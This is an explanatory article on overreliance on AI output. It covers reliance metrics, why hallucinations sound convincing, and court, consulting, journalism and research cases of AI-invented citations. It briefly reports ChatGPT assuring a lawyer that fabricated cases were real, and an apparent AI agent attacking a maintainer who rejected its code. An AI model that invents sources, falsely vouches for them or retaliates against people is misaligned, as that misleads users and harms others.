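# Overreliance on AI outputs: unchecked errors and weakened human skills

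## What does it mean to rely too much on an AI?

Overreliance on AI means accepting wrong output, or using output with less checking than the stakes call for. Concern about overreliance predates chatbots, but generative AI, which produces new text, code, images or analysis on request, has made it an everyday concern. The best-known generative AI systems are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Lawyers, doctors, programmers and students now use them for work that other people will depend on.

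Suppose an analyst at a consulting firm has to describe a manufacturer's finances for a client who is considering lending it money. She asks a chatbot to summarize the manufacturer's annual report and pastes the summary into her own report. In the summary, the company's debt fell by 12% over the year, but in the accounts it rose by 12%. She could have caught the error by spending five minutes with the balance sheet, but the paragraph reads well and her deadline is close, so she sends the report without checking, and the client relies on the wrong figure when making the loan. After two years of working this way, she no longer builds the debt table herself and has lost the habit of checking whether the company's borrowings are consistent with its interest payments. When a similar error appears, she misses it even though she reads the paragraph carefully.

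These two harms can occur separately. The client lost money because a summary was wrong. The analyst, in this story, would have lost her skill even if every summary had been perfect, because she stopped doing the work. Only experiments can settle whether real people lose skills this way. Writers often use one word for both harms. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use "overreliance" for the single failure of judgement and "overdependence" for the long habit of handing over one's thinking, and note that either can arise without the other. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, use "over-reliance" for excessive dependence. Researchers know how to count only the narrower kind, the single failure of judgement.

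### Behaviour, attitude and skill

Relying on an AI means acting on its output, while trusting it is an attitude. Someone who thinks little of chatbots may still paste in a summary when short of time, and someone who thinks highly of them may check every line because their employer requires it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A survey that asks people how much they trust a chatbot therefore does not measure how they use it.

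The opposite mistake to overreliance is underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Both had names long before language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people operate machines (a field called human factors), called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which lead operators to ignore later alarms. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in it, and they thought abuse could promote both misuse and disuse.

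Two more terms from that tradition describe how misuse happens. Complacency is monitoring less closely a system that has usually been right, as when the analyst stops opening the balance sheet. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is correct. The analyst would show this bias if she saw on the balance sheet that debt had risen but kept the chatbot's version.

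Handing over mental work is not a fault in itself. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines its subject as the use of physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Nearly everybody does this all day. Ibrahim and colleagues grant that losing some speed at mental arithmetic by using a calculator is fairly harmless, because the tool is very reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually have minor consequences. They are concerned that none of these conditions clearly holds when people hand over writing, reasoning or judgement to language models.

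Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is failing to learn a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The analyst in the story suffers deskilling. A graduate who joins her team next year, having never built a debt table without a chatbot, is at risk of never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds "mis-skilling", where people absorb the AI's errors as if they were knowledge. These terms have become common especially in medicine, though usage varies. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for something very close to never-skilling.

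Deskilling and never-skilling require different evidence. A study of deskilling has to show that people who could do a task have become worse at it, while a study of never-skilling has to compare learners who had the tool with learners who did not. Both have to measure unassisted performance, meaning how well people do without the AI. There is little technical AI research on the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling, although a keyword search will miss papers that use other terms.

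### Counting the errors that get through

Most experiments measure reliance by giving people a set of AI answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they accept. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and the underreliance rate is the share of right answers they reject.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 76 of the 80 right answers and 12 of the 20 wrong ones, and corrects the other 8. Her overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Her underreliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. She ends up with 76 + 8 = 84 correct answers, against 80 if she had accepted everything. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see this improvement, but not that she had accepted more than half of the chatbot's errors.

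Quite different people can arrive at the same 84%, if every error they catch gets corrected and every right answer they reject gives way to a wrong one:

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Underreliance | Overreliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Checks lightly | 80 | 16 | 0% | 80% | 84% |
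| The user above | 76 | 12 | 5% | 60% | 84% |
| Doubts a great deal | 64 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 84% |

Final accuracy also depends on the user's skill at correcting the errors she catches. If *a* is the share of AI answers that are right, *u* the underreliance rate, *o* the overreliance rate and *c* the share of caught errors that the user corrects, then final accuracy is *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c*. Checking the answers gives better results than accepting them all only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*)*c* is larger than *au*, that is, if the errors corrected outnumber the right answers wrongly rejected. In the example, *c* is 1. If the user could correct only 4 of the 8 errors she caught, her accuracy would be 80%, the same as if she had accepted every answer.

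Accuracy is nonetheless the most common measure, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Eight report how often people agree with the AI. In the example, people agree 88 times out of 100, but that figure doesn't show which 88.

The overreliance rate can include cases where the AI changed nothing because the person would have given the same wrong answer unaided. For this reason, in most of the reviewed experiments, people answer first, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. Researchers can then count only the cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both. They measure how often people keep a right answer despite bad advice, and how often they drop a wrong answer for good advice. This is a better test of whether the AI caused the error, but it requires a first answer, which the analyst never had. The design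 doesn't fit people who delegate a task from the start, as they often do with chatbots.

Ibrahim and colleagues raise a broader objection to measures of this kind. A chatbot's reply may be right in four sentences and wrong in the fifth, the user may reshape it over ten rounds of conversation, and career advice may have no correct answer to score against. Their proposed remedies include planting known errors and recording whether people click through to the sources. Planting errors makes the two rates usable for longer texts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, counted a missed error in a faulty output as overreliance and a needless correction to a sound one as underreliance. Recording clicks helps identify right answers that people accepted without checking. The rates count these as successes, even though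 someone who accepted a patient's dose this way was only lucky that it was right.

The two rates also don't measure harm. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance and is studied too little. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that overreliance is worse in health care, because a worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, while caution is usually safe. Both are probably right about some settings. Rejecting a correct answer does little harm when a colleague is nearby to ask, but considerably more when no one is.

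### Why the errors read so well

A hallucination is false or invented output presented as fact, such as a court case that does not exist. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of where hallucinations come from, and follows the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the patterns in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least roughly twice its error rate when it sorts. Models rarely get spelling and grammar wrong because these follow patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a person's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get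 at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. This largely explains why the errors are fluent. Style is the most patterned part of language, so the sentence is well formed whether or not the date in it is right.

The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's own tests discourage this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% likely to be right.

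*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two explanations besides this one. The first is that human raters, whose preferences steer much of post-training, tend to favour replies that agree with them. The second is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, though the proof gives little indication of how often a model will fail on ordinary questions. The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. Where these signals exist, part of the problem is that the models' answers don't reflect them.

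Readers have good reason to take polish as a sign of competence, because for most of history clear, confident prose took education and effort. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to rate short scholarly-sounding texts from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). When participants had only the text to go on, they gave the false texts an average of 6.28 and the true one 5.78, a difference well within chance. The false texts were about silk and matcha and the true one was about quantum computing, so the subject may have swayed the ratings, but there is no sign that readers could tell true from false. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer explanations also made people more confident in an AI's answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more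 accurate.

Confident wording seems to make people scrutinize an AI's reasoning less without changing how much they trust it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an AI's reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. When the wording was hedged, 50.4% said yes, compared with 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Reported trust was the same for the neutral and confident versions. These percentages appear to include error-free explanations, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. The kind of error made a larger difference than tone. People flagged 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but only 39% of those that left out a necessary step.

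The format of a chatbot's answer makes omissions easy to miss. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, point out that a spreadsheet shows its assumptions in its formulas and a search engine returns sources for the reader to compare, whereas a chatbot gives one finished reply that hides the intermediate steps. If the analyst had built her debt table by hand, she would have had last year's figure and this year's in adjacent cells, but the summary gave her only the word "fell".

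## What has gone wrong in the courts?

Courts keep the best public record of AI errors that got past the person who should have caught them. Lawyers in countries such as the United States and England argue from earlier decisions, which they cite by name and place of publication. Anyone with a legal database can check in minutes whether a cited case exists, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to do so. When a case turns out to be fake, the judge often records who signed the document, which tool they used and what excuse they gave.

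### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier rulings that supported a longer deadline, and he used ChatGPT to look for them. Schwartz's firm blamed its limited research subscription for its poor access to federal cases, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material.

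ChatGPT produced at least six decisions that did not exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with their own quotations and citations. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it in March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find the cases. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered LoDuca to produce copies, and he and Schwartz submitted supposed opinions that ChatGPT had also written.

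Schwartz had tried to check the cases. According to Castel's opinion, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and the chatbot replied that it was. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, it replied that they were real and that he could find them in reputable legal databases.

The model's assurance that the cases existed could not verify them, because the model had also produced the cases. A model that can write a plausible court decision can just as easily write that the decision exists. A useful check compares the output with something the model did not produce, as Avianca's lawyers did when they looked for the cases themselves.

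In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after Avianca's lawyers and the court had questioned them. If they had withdrawn the brief in March, they might well have received only a warning. In a separate ruling that day, he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

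### How many cases are there?

Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025 after noticing how little data anyone had on the problem. He had identified 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Each entry is one decision, however many errors the filing contained, so *Mata* counts once. The court or tribunal must have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, and an opponent's accusation is not enough. However, Charlotin also includes some decisions where AI use remained an allegation, and calls this a judgement call. Most entries concern fake citations, but a few are more unusual. In April 2023, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais over a request to join a case. The request came with a fable the lawyer had co-written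 with ChatGPT.

The count in Charlotin's database leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that the parties resolved before a judge wrote about them. It also depends on which courts publish their decisions. Coverage is strongest for the United States, where court information is easier to get, so the database is a poor basis for comparing countries.

For 2026 he recorded 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The rate fell from about five a day to a little over two.

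Some of the fall is probably due to delay in finding cases, and the database's own totals allow a rough estimate of how many cases are added late. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. If the second quarter's decisions came at an even pace, about 1,630 of the cases now in the database date from before 17 May 2026. The database held 1,455 on that day, so Charlotin seems to have added around 175 of them later, or roughly one in nine. The third quarter would need only 60 late additions to exceed the second quarter's present figure, and the fourth quarter has had the least time for late cases to be added. A real decline is plausible, but its size won't be clear until well into 2027.

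Decisions also lag behind the filings they describe. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, a lawyer filed a faulty brief in January 2026 and the court fined him in November. So a drop in decisions this autumn partly reflects how people worked in the spring or earlier.

Calculating an error rate from these numbers would require knowing how many documents people file. US federal trial courts alone receive several hundred thousand new civil cases a year, each of which can produce dozens of filings, and state courts receive many millions more cases. By comparison, 1,390 decisions worldwide in most of a year is very few. Charlotin regards the problem as minor, and told Robert that he did not see "that many cases, all things considered". He credits the decline largely to better models and tools. He has built an automated reference checker, so he has some stake in people believing that tools help,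 but little in their believing that the problem is small.

The more useful ratio would be errors per AI-assisted filing, but calculating it requires knowing how many filings involve AI. Suppose the share of filings written with AI rose from 10% to 30% while the number containing invented law stayed the same. The error rate among AI-assisted filings would fall by two thirds, but just as many clients and opponents would have to deal with invented law. The error rate should matter to a lawyer deciding whether to use a chatbot, while a court deciding how much time to set aside for the problem should look at the number of bad filings.

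Matthew Lee, an English barrister, is less relaxed than Charlotin in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He knew of two or three British cases in February 2025, and by October 2026 he had collected 100, confirmed or suspected. He had expected the technology to improve so much that the problem would by now be insignificant, and writes that he "was proved wrong". He and Charlotin are partly using different measures, since 100 cases is a large increase on three but still a minute share of what British courts and tribunals handle.

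Many of the people in these databases are not lawyers. In Lee's provisional classification, 64% of the British entries involve people representing themselves, a group that includes unrepresented companies and lawyers acting in their own cases. Another 18% involve lawyers or their firms, and 18% are mixed or unclear. Three of five early entries in Charlotin's database, from April to June 2023, concern people without a lawyer. Lawyers and self-represented people both used chatbots most often, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Lee warns that his percentages do not establish which group makes more errors, since that depends on how much each group files.

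A litigant without a lawyer is in a harder position than Schwartz was. In April 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) dealt with a self-represented man's motion that quoted an earlier decision, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*, as holding that a party "cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery". The quotation sounds plausible and *Deutsch* is a real case, but the case concerned a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the quoted sentence in any decision. Someone with legal training and a database would have discovered this by opening the case, but someone with neither might not know to check.

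### Where the checking broke down

Most of the recent cases involve people who had heard that chatbots invent things, or who had colleagues whose job was to catch such errors. The errors got through at different points.

AI sometimes invents facts rather than law. A defence lawyer in New Mexico took over a murder appeal and asked ChatGPT to summarize the trial. His brief then described police testimony from witnesses who did not exist (Scarcella, 2026, *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*). The state's supreme court held him in contempt, fined him $5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board. He said he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate" facts. Searching a case-law database would not have caught the error. He needed to check the summary against the trial record, the long document he had used ChatGPT to avoid reading.

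Errors also get through when each lawyer counts on someone else to check the work. A second signature adds no protection if the person signing hasn't read the filing. In US federal courts, an out-of-state legal team often works with a local lawyer who is admitted to practise there. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a brief cited authorities invented by AI. The local lawyer said that he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two. LoDuca had been in a similar position in *Mata*, when he signed a colleague's research without reading the cases.

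Judges' offices have also failed to check AI output. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Neals's opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and Wingate's order named parties who had nothing to do with the case. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that both drafts had gone out before the usual review. Opposing lawyers and the judge have a chance to catch an error in a brief before it affects anyone's rights, but a ruling has legal force from the day the court issues it, and the parties have to persuade the judge to withdraw it.

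Correcting a brief can also introduce new errors. Masnick (2026) recounts in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases. Evidently, people don't always check the rest of a document against the sources after an error is caught, as they should.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees in the court that handles Delaware's corporate cases, combines several of these failures. The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief on 22 January 2026, and five days later the defendants reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The next day he admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations before filing. He also filed a corrected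 version that kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

One lawyer's corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that people who manage a company's affairs almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with the company's. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) pointed out that *Perconti* does not contain this idea and is about the use of corporate funds for personal benefit. The lawyer had insisted that his authorities "are real" and that they supported his arguments. A search for the name would have confirmed that *Perconti* exists, but only reading the decision would have shown that it did not support him. Subtler errors like this may become more common as models invent fewer cases.

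The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity's business product, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He had left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 for failing to verify the brief but chose not to penalize the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

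### Fake citations of unknown origin

A fictitious citation does not prove that anyone used AI. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which the defence brief cited two cases that did not exist. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had checked too little. She could not explain how they had got into the brief, but she denied using generative AI to write that part of it. The court did not determine where the citations had come from. It removed them and the arguments attached to them, and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel.

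Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI failures listed the case even though its published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still gave "generative artificial intelligence" as the system involved. As with the lawyer in *Leiske*, the source was real but did not support the claim.

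Her denial doesn't settle the matter either. Earlier in 2026, the same court asked another lawyer whether he had used AI in a divorce appeal, and he said no. Days later he admitted it, and the court suspended him indefinitely while disciplinary proceedings continued, according to VinciWorks' *When AI lies*. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use* (2026) reports 57 errors in his brief's 63 citations.

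The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, decided to continue prosecuting a child for a rape he allegedly committed when he was 11. His mother challenged the decision on his behalf. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a 2024 case, *R v J*, which does not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant a 2009 decision, *R v JTB*. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but did not set out how the false citation had come about, and they held that the error made no difference to the outcome.

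*R v J* could be what the prosecutor says it was, a slip between two similar names, though suspicion of AI is natural because in July the CPS had admitted putting AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal. LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026) reports that there were two. People misremembered case names and copied bad citations from each other long before chatbots. Charlotin does not try to count fake citations with other causes, so his figures can't show how many there would have been without AI. An unknown share of the cases in any such database may be ordinary human error. That share is probably small among briefs with a dozen invented cases and invented quotations, and larger among those with one wrong name.

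### What the courts require

The origin of the error matters less for punishment, because the duty to check applies either way. In US federal courts, that duty comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and many state courts have their own version. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious case for changing it. Castel held in *Mata* that a fake opinion is not existing law.

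Will applied the Delaware version in *Leiske*. Using generative AI to prepare a filing is "not inherently problematic", she wrote, if the lawyer carefully verifies the output. The lawyer cannot pass that duty to a paralegal, let alone an AI program. The rule also makes the firm jointly responsible unless there are exceptional circumstances. She therefore required sworn accounts from both the lawyer and the firm. The lawyer had to state who entered the prompts, how the generated text got into the brief and whether he had personally read the cases when he corrected it. The firm had to produce its AI policies and explain how it had communicated them.

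The High Court in London set out the English position in June 2025, in a judgment on two cases that is usually called *Ayinde*, after the first. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist, and a solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with AI. The court held that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before relying on it, even when someone else did the research. It listed its powers, which range from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to make sure their people comply.

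Some courts now require filers to certify whether they used AI and checked its output. Since December 2024, the federal court in Nebraska has required every brief to include a certificate, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. It must state either that the author used no generative AI or that a human signatory verified all the generated text, including every citation. This adds little to Rule 11's existing requirements, but it reminds signatories of their duty just before filing and makes a later claim of ignorance hard to believe. A false certificate is also a second offence, and is easier to prove than a lack of reasonable inquiry.

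### Penalties, and who pays

Penalties vary widely. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware imposed none on a lawyer who had quickly disclosed his AI errors and taken full responsibility, but warned that any repetition might bring sanctions. The fines in *Leiske*, in *Mata*, and in New Mexico ranged from $2,500 to $5,000. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) mentions a sanctions order of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal court in Alabama removed a lawyer from the case.

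Candour seems to explain much of the difference. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed fabricated quotations. When the court demanded an explanation, he claimed he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention the AI. The Justice Department's internal investigators found that he had intentionally violated his duty of candour and referred him for possible discipline. The suspended Nebraska lawyer had also lied about using AI, though his 57 errors might have led to serious discipline anyway.

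Clients often lose more than their lawyers do. In *Prososki v. Regan*, the lawyer who denied using AI was representing a husband in a divorce, and the Nebraska Supreme Court struck out the brief and dismissed the husband's appeal. The Oregon Supreme Court likewise dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). In *Smith*, a criminal defendant lost any arguments that rested on the two fictitious cases. Clients can sometimes sue their lawyers for negligence, but winning damages does not restore a dismissed appeal.

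Opposing parties also have to spend hours establishing that a cited case does not exist. Courts can shift the cost of that work. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes the Ader case, in which counsel at first denied using unvetted AI and the judge ordered both the defendants and their counsel to cover the plaintiff's reasonable costs from the delay. Unlike a fine payable to the court, this compensates the party who did the checking. It also made the clients pay for errors in briefs that their lawyers had prepared.

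### Have the penalties deterred anyone?

*Mata* made headlines around the world in 2023, but the number of cases kept growing for more than two years afterwards. The Alabama judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* argued for harsher measures on the grounds that if fines and public embarrassment were effective, there would not be so many cases to cite. The growth is weak evidence that these penalties failed, because far more people were using chatbots in 2025 than in 2023, and the number of cases might have grown faster without them.

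Small fines may not deter many lawyers. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief takes four hours, which the lawyer could otherwise bill at $400 an hour, so checking costs $1,600. A $2,500 fine outweighs that only if a lawyer who skips the check has more than a 64% chance of paying it. Most unchecked briefs presumably contain no invented case, so the real chance is far lower. If penalties deter anyone, it is probably through the much larger threat of losing a licence or a client. But no penalty can deter people who don't know that they are taking a risk. The New Mexico lawyer said that he had not understood how large the risk was when he used ChatGPT in 2025, about two years after *Mata*. The lawyer in *Leiske* presumably did understand it, given his role at the firm, but he thought that others had dealt with it.

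To the extent that it is real, the decline in 2026 could be due to better models and tools, as Charlotin suggests, or to lawyers becoming more careful. Better models help everyone who uses them. People representing themselves can lose their case or have to pay costs, but only lawyers face professional discipline. If discipline is behind the decline, cases involving lawyers should have fallen considerably faster than the rest. Charlotin's database labels each entry by the kind of party involved, so anyone could check this once the late entries for 2026 are in. The result would not be conclusive, because lawyers may also have moved to better research tools sooner than the public. Comparing federal courts that require certificates with similar courts that don't would help to separate the two explanations, since lawyers in both can buy the same tools.

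## What has gone wrong in other professions?

When a lawyer cites a fake case, the opposing side has good reason to look it up. Few other professions have anyone with that incentive. Outside the courts, errors have often come to light because people discovered words or research falsely attributed to them, sometimes months after publication.

The known incidents, like the court databases, can't show how common errors are because they leave out errors that nobody noticed and most that a colleague caught in time. Accounting Today's *Humans* describes a medical organization whose AI ordering system confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases. A manual review caught the mistake, which became public only because a consultant told the story. Few fields count the errors people make without AI, so there is little to compare these incidents with.

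### Consulting

In December 2024 Australia's employment department, DEWR, hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system it uses to penalize jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The final report, dated July 2025, cited two books that the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and attributed a made-up quotation to a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). A journalist then asked the department about the errors.

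DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. Letters the department later released show that Deloitte had also used it to complete and format citations and to summarize a court case, and conceded that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had not told the department about these other uses, contrary to its own policy. The department demanded the return of the last instalment, A$97,587, or about 22% of the A$440,000 price, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund.

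Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings had not changed. In its letter listing the revisions, it said it had added a note about the AI that analysed the code, which the client had approved. It did not mention adding one about the AI that handled the citations.

Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page health staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. Six months after the province published the plan, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not seem to exist. Deloitte cited one of them to support the claim that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom Deloitte listed as an author of that paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis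 or had the financial data for one.

Deloitte stood by its recommendations and said it had used AI only "to support a small number of research citations", according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). This suggests that someone wrote the claims first and looked for support afterwards. Removing the fake paper corrects the footnote but leaves the claim about savings without the evidence Deloitte offered for it. The province's health department also defended the plan, saying its main value was a forecasting model that the false citations did not affect. That may be true of the model, but it doesn't support the advice on recruitment.

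A resident complained to the province's accounting regulator, which replied that it had no jurisdiction. The province had hired Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, and the regulator oversees only the accounting firm, Deloitte LLP (Brake, 2026, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). Lawyers who file fake cases can lose their licences, but management consultants generally aren't licensed.

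In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes and credited it to two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting fake references, checked all 27 of the report's citations in *Chasing the Hallucinations*. It judged 16 to be hallucinated, according to Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. That count may be slightly high because it includes a dead link to an article that GPTZero says may once have existed. EY withdrew the report in May 2026.

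Checking the citations would have taken an afternoon, but a careful reading alone would have revealed one of the errors. In the summary, EY valued the world's loyalty points at $200 billion and stated that 30% to 50% of them go unused, or $60 billion to $100 billion. On page 10, EY valued the unused points alone at $200 billion. Ghani, an accounting manager, points out that a routine comparison of the report's figures would have caught this.

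Other large firms have had similar trouble with reports they published to attract business. KPMG withdrew one about AI agents in June 2026, eight months after publication. The bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators had said that its descriptions of their AI projects were wrong or misleading (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). Emailing each organization before publication would probably have prevented this. PwC published marketing reports aimed at clients in the Middle East that contained AI hallucinations (The Irish Times, 2026, *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations*). In November, Accenture was accused of publishing a research paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

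### Journalism and publishing

In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. He had rejected code from an apparent AI agent, which then posted an attack on him. The story attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. He said so publicly, and the site withdrew the story within two days. Benj Edwards, one of its two authors, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of the blog for a direct quotation (404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). Edwards could have checked each sentence in seconds by searching the blog for it. The site later fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*.

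Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026 with a foreword by a Nobel laureate and praise from well-known journalists. The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reports more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters reviewed. Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. He took responsibility and promised to correct future editions.

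When the reporters asked the people quoted, Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, said that the two quotations attributed to her were not in her book and were also wrong. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher, thought the ideas attributed to him were consistent with his work, but as far as he knew he had never used one of the phrases. Even an editor who knew McIntyre's work well would probably have let that quotation through, because only checking it against the source could have revealed the problem.

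### Research

Research is unusual because auditors have checked whole collections of papers instead of waiting for complaints. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues screened nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to works that do not exist. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz told 林 that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026).

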